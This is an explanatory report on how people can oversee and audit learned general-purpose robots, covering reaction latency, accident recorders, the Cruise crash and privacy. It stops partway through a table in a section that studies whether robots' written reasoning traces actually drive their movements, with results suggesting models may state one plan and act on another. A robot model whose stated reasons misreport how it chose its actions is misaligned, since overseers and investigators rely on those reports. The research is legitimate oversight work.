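# Human oversight and observability of general-purpose robots that reason and adapt

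## What is a general-purpose learning robot, and what does overseeing one require?

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many tasks in places that nobody has arranged for it, following instructions in ordinary language. The leading designs run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers train the network, largely on recordings of robots at work, instead of programming the movements by hand. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe such machines as combining the body of a classical robot, which has little autonomy, with the autonomy of a software agent. They also acknowledge that "embodied AI", the fashionable name for the field, is partly a marketing label for something that grew out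 of ordinary robotics.

Older industrial robots are much easier to supervise. An engineer programs a welding arm's path in advance and the arm repeats it, so anyone can look up where it will be at a given moment. A fence keeps people out of reach. Mint, reporting from a trade fair in Chicago, described such machines as "deterministic", because fixed rules produce a constant result, and humanoids that run on AI as "probabilistic". Some of the new robots are still kept apart from people too. Humanoids made by Agility, an Oregon company, work behind Plexiglas in an auto-parts factory.

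Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes robots gradually moving from assembly lines into homes, offices and shops. Roboticists call these places unstructured, meaning that nobody has fixed beforehand where objects lie or who will walk past. In the strict sense, a robot adapts when memory, further training or software updates change its behaviour after delivery, so that it may reach differently next month for the same cup in the same spot. A robot whose model has not changed since delivery will also reach differently if the cup is somewhere new, but it is only applying the same policy to a new image.

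Suppose a two-armed robot on wheels is clearing a kitchen table with a hot pan on it when a child walks in. A factory would keep the child out. In a kitchen, somebody has to notice her, understand what the robot is about to do, and change it if necessary. How hard that is depends on how the robot turns images into motion.

### From camera image to motor command

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the general form of a robot's policy as π(A | o). The observation o consists of the current camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, often about a second long, that the policy outputs at once. The policy π is a probability distribution over chunks, so the same scene can lead to more than one movement. Some designs split the policy in two. A high-level policy, π_high(z | images, instruction), produces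 an intermediate goal z, and a low-level policy, π_low(A | images, joints, z), produces the movements to achieve it. The goal z may be a phrase, a path drawn across the image or a picture of the desired result. Its form matters for oversight because a person might be able to read the robot's next aim from z before the arm moves.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type. The company Physical Intelligence has run it on various robots, including two-armed mobile ones, and has tested it in kitchens that were not in its training data.

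The model takes in the robot's joint positions and images from a front camera, a camera on each wrist and, on the mobile robots, a backward-facing camera. It can also take in up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced one second apart.

A slower layer then interprets the instruction. Given "clean the kitchen", a high-level policy writes the next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". A person can supply the subtask instead, which Ai and colleagues call coaching. A separate image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The robot keeps moving while the picture is generated, which takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors. The system makes a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

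The faster layer consists of a vision-language network with 4 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 860 million. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in five steps into a chunk of 50 movements. Most of the company's robots run at 50 movements a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a newer chunk. One pass through the model takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest set-up and 127 with memory and goal pictures switched on.

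The lowest layer is a plain motor controller of a type engineers have used for decades. It pushes each joint towards its target in proportion to the remaining error and damps the motion, without representing pans or children.

These numbers limit how quickly the robot can react. Suppose the child comes into view just after the cameras have delivered the images for one chunk. The robot may run 25 movements, which takes half a second, before the next pass begins, and that pass can take another 127 milliseconds. The first movement that could reflect her presence then comes about 0.6 seconds after she appears. In that time, a hand travelling at half a metre a second covers about 30 centimetres. This assumes that training has led the policy to move differently around children, which task scores don't measure. Ai and colleagues report task success rates that are often above 90% for tasks seen in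 training and between 60 and 80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They add that with a dataset this large it is hard to establish which tasks are unseen. A supervisor who wants to watch more closely when the robot is doing something unfamiliar therefore gets no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar tasks from the developer.

Other makers divide the work differently. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account of its humanoid, describes a slow "System 2" that interprets scenes and language, a "System 1" that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a "System 0" of 10 million parameters that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions. System 2 passes down "latents", lists of numbers with no fixed meaning in words, so a bystander could not read them as they could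 the sentence π0.7 uses at this stage.

### Where such robots work in late 2026

Production of humanoid robots is well ahead of evidence that they are being used. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to an industry ministry official cited by Global Times (2026). These totals include all humanoids produced, regardless of what software they run or what work they do. By comparison, five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics figure cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

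The factory deployments are narrow. The same outlet reports that in a ten-month pilot at BMW's South Carolina plant in 2025, a Figure robot moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, and BMW put up extra barriers around it. Tesla told investors in October 2026 that it had begun producing its Optimus humanoid, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* notes that Tesla is keeping this year's units in-house for testing and data collection. The candidates for hospitals are simpler. Mint mentions wheeled robots with arms, in development at Cobot, that can push carts at walking speed.

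Homes are a harder setting. Figure says that its newer Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had not trained in, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. At that rate, somebody has to finish or redo nearly half the jobs. 1X is taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000 and has built human help into the product. As SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains, NEO does basic chores alone, and for unfamiliar ones the owner books a session in which an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls its movements directly from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Cooking is off limits at first. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* points out that a robot that does a task once is far easier to build than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and predicts that the first uses will be low-intensity work, perhaps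 around the home. If that is right, people without training will be supervising these robots early on.

### What observability means for a learned policy

Observability here means how well a person can tell, from what the robot records and displays, what state it is in and why it acts as it does. Roboticists borrowed the word from control engineering and software engineering, and its older meanings do not fit learned policies easily.

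In control theory, a system is observable when an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs over a finite stretch of time. In a simple linear system, the state x is a list of n numbers that evolves as x(k+1) = F x(k), and the measurements are y(k) = C x(k). The measurements determine the state if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CF, CF², …, CF^(n−1) has rank n. For example, the state of a trolley on a rail is its position and speed. An engineer can work out the speed from two position readings, but cannot work out where the trolley started from any number of speed readings alone.

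The heat of the pan poses the same problem as the trolley's starting point. π0.7 takes in images and joint positions, and neither measures temperature. Unless steam or a lit burner is in view, nobody can tell from even a complete record of the robot's operation how hot the pan was, which is the fact that matters most.

Engineers who have the model can copy every number the network computes while producing a chunk. But these numbers aren't labeled, as the trolley's state variables are, so even a full copy doesn't show which of them represent the child, or whether any do. Someone who has only the outputs knows even less, because a great many internal states could produce the same chunk. For two six-jointed arms with a gripper each, a chunk consists of 700 numbers, 14 for each of 50 movements.

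Software engineers use the word more practically, to mean that they can trace a fault to its cause from the logs and other records a system already produces. In hand-written code, they can trace the fault to a line or a condition, but a learned policy may have no such line. Figure says that System 0 alone replaced 109,504 lines of C++. Even repeating the fault takes care, because the chunk starts from random noise. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), a paper on surgical robots, states that once the inputs, the model's parameters and the solver settings are fixed, the initial noise sample determines the whole chunk. Engineers therefore cannot reproduce the movement from a log that includes the video and the instruction but omits the noise. With a complete log, they can reproduce the arm's swing to the left, but they still have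 to find out why it happened.

Different parties may also hold different parts of the records. Physical Intelligence began offering its models as a hosted service in October 2026 (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), so a customer's robot can run on a model on someone else's servers. The company advertises that it can update these models rapidly. After an accident, the robot's owner might have the video, while the company knows which version of the model was running.

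### What effective oversight needs

Oversight is supervision by a person who can understand what the robot is doing and change the outcome in time. An intervention is anything that person does to stop, redirect, correct or take over the robot, such as shouting "leave the pan", pressing a stop button or using a teleoperation headset. Research on oversight mostly concerns AI in general, in fields such as hiring and driving, but it applies well to robots. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants defined human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. Being present is therefore not enough, and the paper lists four things that effective oversight depends on.

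- Epistemic access: the person can get at the relevant facts. In the kitchen these include the heat of the pan and the robot's next move.
- Causal power: the person can change what the system does and what follows from it. A button that halts the arms does nothing about a pan already sliding off the table.
- Self-control, which one can read as fitness for the task. Someone who is exhausted, untrained or minding six other robots may have the facts and the button and still fail to act.
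- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk. A remote operator whose pay depends on finished jobs has a motive to let the robot carry on.

The list builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that Langer and colleagues summarise. Sterz and her co-authors also claim that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. There is good reason to accept this, since a person who could not have known about the danger, or could not have done anything about it, is hard to blame and is also a poor safeguard. The claim seems weaker when responsibility comes from an earlier choice. A parent who switches the robot on and goes out to the garden seems responsible for what happens next but is in no position to prevent it.

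In a home, different people also tend to meet different conditions. The parent knows that the pan is hot and hears the child coming, but has little insight into the robot. A remote operator can see through the robot's cameras and move its arms, but in 1X's arrangement connects only when the owner has booked a session and let the operator in. The manufacturer can examine the model days later. The seminar report allows for shared oversight, which helps only if what one person knows reaches another who can act on it. The law does not settle who is responsible for oversight either. In the same report, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the EU's AI Act does not oblige private end-users to carry it out.

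Lauber-Rönsberg also separates forms of human involvement by when they happen. A person may approve an output before it takes effect, monitor the system as it runs and step in if needed, or examine a result after someone has contested it. For a robot, the chunk rate determines where approval is feasible. At 15 or 25 movements per chunk, π0.7 starts about 2 to 3.3 new chunks per second, or 600 to 1,000 in five minutes of clearing a table, which is too many for a person to approve one by one. A person can approve the whole job, or each subtask if the system is designed to put the subtask into words. Someone monitoring the work can catch what nobody foresaw, such as the child, but must be attentive and have a fast way to intervene. A review afterwards can take as long as necessary, and although it comes too late to help this child, it may do a lot to help other children later.

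### What the kitchen supervisor would have to know and do

| What the supervisor has to know | By when | What the supervisor has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The pan is hot | Before the robot starts the job | Move the pan, or exclude it from the task |
| The robot is about to pick up the pan, and where it will take it | Before the gripper closes, so usually within seconds | Give it a different subtask |
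| A child has come in, and how close she is to the arms | Within a fraction of a second if an arm is moving near her | Stop or slow the arms |
| What the grippers hold, and what a sudden stop would do to it | Before choosing how to stop | Choose between freezing, setting the pan down and backing away |
| Whether the robot's behaviour now takes account of the child | Before letting it continue | Keep it still, or take over by teleoperation |
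| Which images, subtask, noise sample and model version produced the movement | Afterwards, before the robot does a similar job | Obtain the records and get the manufacturer to correct the model |

A parent standing at the table could manage a fair part of this without special equipment, but not the child's sudden approach. Even an alert adult needs a good part of a second to react to something unexpected, the robot's policy may need 0.6 seconds before it can respond, and an operator watching from another city also has the delay of the video link. Some automatic protection has to cover that interval. The person is responsible for the moments just before and just after it, when the choice of how to stop the robot matters a good deal, since an arm that goes limp while holding a hot pan above a child's head may do more harm than one that keeps moving.

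## What should a robot record so that an accident can be reconstructed?

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously log sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators need such a log to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that accountability depends on it. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield added that the law should require these recorders.

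### The draft standard and the mock accidents

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another counts the entries and dates the oldest and newest. The rest hold operating data, for which the draft provides these fields:

- the commanded and actual position of each motor
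- battery level and the state of the wireless connection
- touch, infrared, line-following, tilt, acceleration and temperature readings
- sound clips and still camera frames
- typed or spoken commands and the robot's replies
- a code for the robot's latest decision, with a reason if there is one

Every field on this list is optional. The draft requires only the time, the size of the record and a checksum, so a robot that logged nothing else could comply. The suggested rates are also low, with motor positions recorded every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the team had tried its first recorders on the small robots e-puck and MiRo, and these rates may suit them. They are too low for the robot in the kitchen, because in two seconds π0.7 starts at least four new action chunks and a hand can travel a metre.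 A child could walk in, touch the pan and run out between two camera frames. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) had already anticipated that different kinds of robot would need separate standards.

The RoboTIPS project, which developed the draft, also tested recorders by staging accidents with volunteers. In July 2022 it ran a full mock investigation involving a Pepper care robot. The third staged accident used a powered exoskeleton for the arms. It took place on 21 February 2024, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* (2024). *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. A warehouse worker wearing the device gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later the worker is lifting a box alone when it drops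 on his face. Two investigators who had not watched the enactment interviewed everyone and read the log, which held 12 values for each second.

The investigators were highly confident that the box fell because the exoskeleton lost power, since every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but because of a fault that day, the recorder had no muscle-sensor readings.

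Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also recommend a "heartbeat" entry meaning "powered up and working", because a broken recorder could also write zeros. The zeros therefore seem less conclusive than they claim. The UN rules for event recorders in cars, published on EUR-Lex, handle a similar problem by requiring the recorder to store a sensor's failure as a failure. The investigators also asked for a tool to plot or play back the data. They thought reading the log before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive but incomplete.

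This was a one-day exercise, and the scenario contained a fault that is easy to find in a log. When a learned policy makes a bad choice, no value drops to zero. For example, a robot's arm could carry a hot pan over a child's head while the motors follow their commands and the battery is fine.

### Transparency levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to let assessors test transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which sets a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable) for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot either has the property required at a given level or lacks it. Level 1 requires what a well-designed system of the time had or could easily add, while some higher levels require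 techniques that were still research problems.

Accident investigators need to establish as fully as possible what happened before and during the accident and, ideally, how the robot made its decisions. Winfield and colleagues consider something like a flight recorder essential. Users need to understand what the robot is doing and why, and to be able to predict what it will do. A robot might answer "why did you do that?" in plain language and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?". The parent in the kitchen could ask what it will do if a child comes in, though its answer might not be true. The scales for investigators and users are independent, so a robot can score well for investigators and badly for the people who live with it.

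### What a learned policy adds to the list

The 2022 draft covers commands and decisions, but it was written for robots whose decisions, such as "turn left" or "stop", fit a numbered list. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model needs additional entries.

| What to record | What it could settle in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| The instruction and all other text in the model's prompt | Whether the parent said to leave the pan alone |
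| Memory contents, including earlier camera frames | Whether the child appeared in any image the model used |
| The reasoning trace, subtask and any goal picture | What the robot's stated next aim was |
| Each action chunk proposed, and the movements executed | Whether the model produced the swing or other software altered it |
| Model, software and settings versions | Which other robots may have the same fault |
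| The random noise, or the seed that generated it | Whether engineers can reproduce the chunk |
| Times of each image, model call and motor command, on one clock | How old the images were when the arm moved |
| Monitor alarms, with the readings behind them | Whether anyone had a warning |
| Human interventions, including failed ones | Whether somebody tried to stop the robot |

A robot should record proposed and executed movements separately because they often differ. π0.7, for instance, carries out at most half of each chunk of actions it proposes. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes robot-testing software with a component that decides after each completed action whether to run the next one in the sequence or query the policy again with fresh images. A log of joint positions alone would not show what the robot had been about to do when the plan changed.

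The model version is easy to record but hard for an outsider to verify. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable and time-stamped link between a behaviour and the model, configuration and other context that produced it. Without this link, an investigator who has no access to the model has to rely on the provider's account of which version was running. This problem applies to robots that run on hosted models, which the provider can update overnight.

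### Why a replay may go differently

An engineer with a complete log can feed the recorded images back into the model and compare the resulting chunk with the logged one. The two should match if the log includes the noise, but rounding may make them differ slightly. Computers round when they add, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order if it is a newer type or is serving several robots at once. Compressed video also causes a mismatch, because the policy worked from the original frames and the log holds approximations of them.

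For a single chunk these differences are usually small, but they grow if the engineer lets a robot or a simulator carry on from there. If the hand ends up a millimetre further left, the next image is slightly different, so the next chunk differs too, and some seconds later the gripper may take the pan by the rim instead of the handle. Delays have the same effect, because they change which image the model works from. *NovaFabric* (2026), a report on a recorder for software agents, specifies what each of its replay modes runs again and what it blocks. Such a recorder can give an agent the stored reply from a web service, but a log from a kitchen doesn't show what would have happened after a movement that the robot didn't make the first time.

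Engineers can still estimate how likely the movement was by running the model many times from the moment before the accident, with new random noise each time, and counting how often the arm swings towards the child. If it does so in half the runs, the policy has a serious fault. If it never does so in 300 independent runs, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate for that recorded scene is below 1%. That is reassuring only if the robot rarely meets such scenes.

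### How much to store, and for how long

Suppose a robot compresses the video from each of its four cameras to 4 megabits a second, and logs three 4-byte values for each of its 40 joints 1,000 times a second.

- Cameras: 4 × 4 Mbit/s = 16 Mbit/s, or 2 MB/s
- Joints: 40 × 3 × 4 bytes × 1,000 per second = 0.48 MB/s
- Total: 2.48 MB/s, or about 71 GB in an eight-hour shift

A one-terabyte drive would hold 14 shifts. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, list 32 GB of built-in storage for the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. At the same recording rate, that storage would fill up in just over three and a half hours, even if it held nothing else.

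Video takes up four-fifths of the total, and the entries specific to a learned policy need very little space. A π0.7 chunk of 700 numbers takes 2.8 kB at 4 bytes each, so 3.3 chunks a second come to less than 10 kB/s. With the joint values reduced to 50 readings a second, chunks and joints together need under 1 GB a shift. Storing the exact images that went into the model takes more space. If the model takes in four images of 224 by 224 pixels at each call, storing them uncompressed adds about 2 MB/s and roughly doubles the space needed for video.

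It therefore makes sense to keep the small records for months and the video only briefly, subject to any legal retention periods. The 2022 draft uses a rolling buffer, in which new entries overwrite the oldest once the storage is full. Car event recorders continuously refresh the data in temporary memory and save it permanently when triggered. For a robot, ten minutes of everything in the budget above takes 1.5 GB.

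Choosing the triggers for saving a recording is harder for a robot than for a car, because a robot can be involved in an injury without the violent jolt of a car crash. For example, a child might burn her hand on a pan that the robot has just put down. Stop-button presses, monitor alarms, spoken protests and sudden changes in joint force could all serve as triggers, and the household also needs a button to save the recording. These triggers would still miss some harm, such as a burn that the parent only finds that evening.

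The log must also be hard to alter without detection. The draft's checksum is non-cryptographic, so it catches accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can compute a new checksum. Engineers can make forgery harder to hide by giving each record r(i) a fingerprint h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)), where H is a cryptographic hash function. Changing one record then changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain, so the robot should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside party. *NovaFabric* likewise seals each run as a "capsule" that others can audit. A seal cannot show that the original readings were correct or that the recorder captured everything.

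An intruder who takes control of the robot could alter the log before the robot seals it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a G1, using keys that were the same on every unit.

### The recorders in automated cars

Rules for cars with automated driving are the nearest legal precedent. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, the DSSAD's main purposes are to monitor safety performance and to establish when the automated system was in control. The data may also be used to settle liability.

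UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends recording more than this. The system should log time-stamped events, such as automated driving turning on or off, the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, and the car falling back to a safer state. Around a trigger such as a collision, it should also record the vehicle's motion and sensor information continuously. By 2026 UNECE's working party, GRVA, had moved this guidance into the annexes of a new UN regulation on automated driving, and Sweden had asked whether Regulation 157 would be brought into line. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on which data the new rules should cover and explicitly included incident investigation as an aim.

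Recording who was in control would be just as useful in a home robot. With 1X's NEO, for example, an investigator would need to know whether the model or a remote employee was moving the arms. But a log of control changes and vehicle motion leaves out the reason for a movement. It would show that the robot was acting on its own when it lifted the pan, and how fast it moved, but it wouldn't include the instruction, the subtask or the rejected chunks.

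### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human-driven Nissan knocked her into its path. The data were detailed enough that *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) could use two published investigation reports to reconstruct the sequence in hundredths of a second. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

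The reports could identify the car's misreading because its software had an explicit category called "side impact". A policy that maps images directly to movements may have no such category, in which case the same mistake would leave no comparable entry in the log.

Cruise's difficulties came from how people passed the record on. Within seconds of the collision, the car sent remote staff in Arizona a three-second video that showed only the collision. The dragging began 1.83 seconds after impact and ended at 8.8 seconds. The staff also connected to the car's live video, and Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team didn't work it out until early the next morning.

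By then Cruise had a 45-second video that included the dragging, and its employees planned to show it to officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published, reports that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings. The employees who met with officials meant to let the "video speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

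That afternoon Cruise filed a written report with the federal road safety agency but left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day but did not correct the report. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead in the meetings. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the written report and agreed to pay $500,000.

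The agency received the evidence, but the account that came with it gave officials no reason to look for the worst part. Officials who depend on a company to choose, play and explain a recording can miss what it contains. A family would be in a weaker position than a federal agency. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that outside investigators often depend on a provider's voluntary cooperation. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, and so would a copy of the log that the owner can read without the manufacturer's tools.

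### Recording in homes and workplaces

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an accident can also reveal family life at home or what colleagues do at work, because the cameras run for the whole shift and most shifts contain no accident. In the exoskeleton exercise, the investigators used the machine's log to judge whether an employee had pushed somebody in an argument. The evidence happened to favour him, but few workers would expect investigators to use data from their lifting equipment for this purpose.

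The Unitree G1 is the commercial humanoid whose outgoing data is best documented. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, working with the security company Alias Robotics, captured ten minutes of its traffic. The robot sent status reports to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its user. Each report was about 4.5 kB and contained battery data, body orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, and a list of running services. The researchers also found continuous audio and camera streams on the robot's internal network, along with software for sending video to the cloud, but they could not confirm that any audio or images left the robot.

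The full report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), is less careful and lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. The traffic figures do not settle whether it does. A 4.5 kB report every five minutes averages about 120 bits a second, but the brief gives about 1.03 megabits a second for the main connection during the capture and does not explain the gap. Its claim that the transmissions breach European data protection law is the researchers' own reading, and they recommend a type of AI defence that Alias Robotics develops. Even if the robot sends only a snapshot every five minutes, that data goes to the manufacturer without the owner's knowledge and would be nearly useless for reconstructing an accident.

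The first proposed protection is to notify people. Under IEEE 7001, a robot at the lower levels for bystanders must identify itself as a machine, and at higher levels it must warn people and tell them about the data it records. This helps adult visitors, but a small child cannot read a notice or agree to it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that people are not asked for consent and cannot opt out. But if opting out turns off the recorder as well as the upload, there may be no evidence when a guest is injured.

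Keeping encrypted video on the robot, and overwriting it unless there is an incident, would avoid most of this conflict. *NovaFabric* includes controls that require two people, and a robot could likewise require both the owner and an investigator to unlock a saved recording. Blurring faces before storage protects visitors but changes the images, so engineers could no longer run the model on what it had received. Local storage leaves the evidence with an owner who may be to blame and could wipe it. As a partial remedy, an outside party could hold the fingerprints from the chained log, which are only 32 bytes each with a common hash function. That party would learn nothing about what happened in the kitchen, but could tell if somebody had altered or deleted the record.

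## Do a robot's stated reasons show why it acted?

Suppose the log from the kitchen contains two sentences that the robot's model wrote just before the arm swung left: "The child is near the table. Move the pan to the counter." These sentences may state the reason for the swing, but the model could also have written them and computed the movement from something else in the image.

The same model that outputs the action chunk generates this type of reasoning trace before the robot moves. Other software can produce an account afterwards from the logs. Signals of intent, such as a head turning towards the pan, a coloured light or a path projected onto the floor, show bystanders what the robot is about to do, though usually not why. Engineers can also examine the network's internal activity, but the people in the kitchen have only the words and signals.

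### Reasons written before the movement

Language models solve many problems better if they write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted it to OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. Before each movement, their version writes the following in a fixed order:

- the task, rephrased
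- a plan
- the subtask to do now
- a direction, such as "move left"
- the gripper's position in the image
- the name and position of each object

The training data consisted of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control without noting their reasons. Zawalski and colleagues used other AI models to add reasons later. One model described the scene, another located the objects, and a program calculated the direction of movement from the arm's recorded motion over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote a plan and a brief explanation to fit. The reasons in the training data are therefore guesses about why a person moved the arm. A policy trained on them learns to write plausible reasons alongside movements, but may or may not learn to move for those reasons.

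Writing reasoning traces still improved the robot's performance. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 44% to 66% with the usual camera position, and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one, compared with the same model trained without reasoning. The traces also helped to diagnose errors. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its trace showed that the model had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver.

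A person could also correct the robot through the text. In one experiment, an operator interrupted each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to reflect the remark, and the policy used the new version for five steps. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Two models that wrote no traces received the same kind of help through their instructions and gained less. Zawalski and colleagues found that traces and movements often correlated strongly, but they warn that a model could write one plan and carry out another.

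The drawback is that reasoning slows the robot down. The reasoning model produces about 350 tokens (word fragments and numbers) per step, compared with seven for OpenVLA. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) measured 1 to 1.2 decisions a second for such a policy on a data-centre processor, and 0.3 to 0.5 on a gaming card, in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. If the child appears just after the model has started writing, the robot's next movement may not take her into account for one to three seconds. Zawalski and colleagues saved time by keeping the plan and other parts of the trace fixed for five steps, but the plan on a parent's screen may then date from before the child came in.

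Google DeepMind built shorter notes into its robot models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planning model that breaks a request into instructions and a vision-language-action model that carries them out. Before the robot moves, the second model can write its next step, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, and then describe how the arm, wrist and fingers will move. With this "thinking" switched on, robots got noticeably further in multi-step tasks. The Google team says people can also read the notes to predict the robot's next steps. It expects this to improve trust and safety, but describes the evidence as qualitative.

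The successors keep the emphasis on reasoning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new generation in July 2026, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented its planning model. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports Google's claim that the new model lets robots "reason through every movement". Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* explains that the planner can work on the next step while the current action is still running, which removes pauses. A display of the planner's latest text could therefore describe a movement that hasn't begun, so it would need to show which action each line belongs to. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced another version as Google's most capable vision-language-action model.

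### How to test whether the text drives the movement

A reasoning trace that improves a robot's performance doesn't necessarily show why the robot acted. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action.

A reasoning policy first draws a trace z from π(z | o) and then an action chunk A from π(A | o, z). The observation o appears in both steps, so the network can compute the movement directly from the images and ignore what it has just written. To find out whether it does, researchers hold the scene fixed, replace z with a different text z′ (or delete it), and measure the average change in the movement:

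Δ = E[A | o, z′] − E[A | o, z]

If Δ is close to zero, the text had no influence on that movement. A large Δ shows that the text had an influence, but any unfamiliar text might disturb the arm's movement, regardless of its meaning. The trace is faithful only if the movement changes in the way the new text describes. For example, replacing "lift the pan" with "leave the pan" should keep the gripper away from the pan.

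Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition also requires that the observation affect the action only through the trace. This seems too strict for a kitchen robot. A few sentences can't specify the exact angle of a pan handle, and the arm would react late to a child if the model had to write about her first.

*Do What You Say* (2025) instead examines the gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. This gap is easier to measure because measuring it requires only the text and a record of what the robot did. But a plan can match the robot's actions without having caused them.

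### What the tests have found

Chen and colleagues tested whether a policy still needs to write out its reasoning once it has been trained on written reasoning. They left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the policy could act with or without writing it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded in 89.4% of attempts without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always wrote its reasoning. Extra computing time doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning, since a policy with added blank tokens had a success rate 3.8 points lower on average than an ordinary policy. Most of the gain on these tasks seems to come from learning to produce the reasoning during training, with little added by writing it out when the policy acts.

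On a real arm with more varied tasks, however, the policy that wrote out its reasoning did best. Without the text, the arm chose the wrong object and collided with things more often. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the model to memorise the reasoning. Even so, policies that skip the text run about three times as fast, which gives manufacturers a reason to remove the only part of the process that an owner could read.

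Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms that writes a new reasoning trace before each chunk of ten movements. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different texts in place of the entire trace.

| Text given to the policy | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% |
| A correct trace | 89% |
| Own trace, with what the gripper holds reversed | 87% |
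| Own trace, with object names changed | 87% |
| Own trace, with spatial statements reversed | 88% |
| Own trace, with "grasp" and "release" exchanged | 91% |
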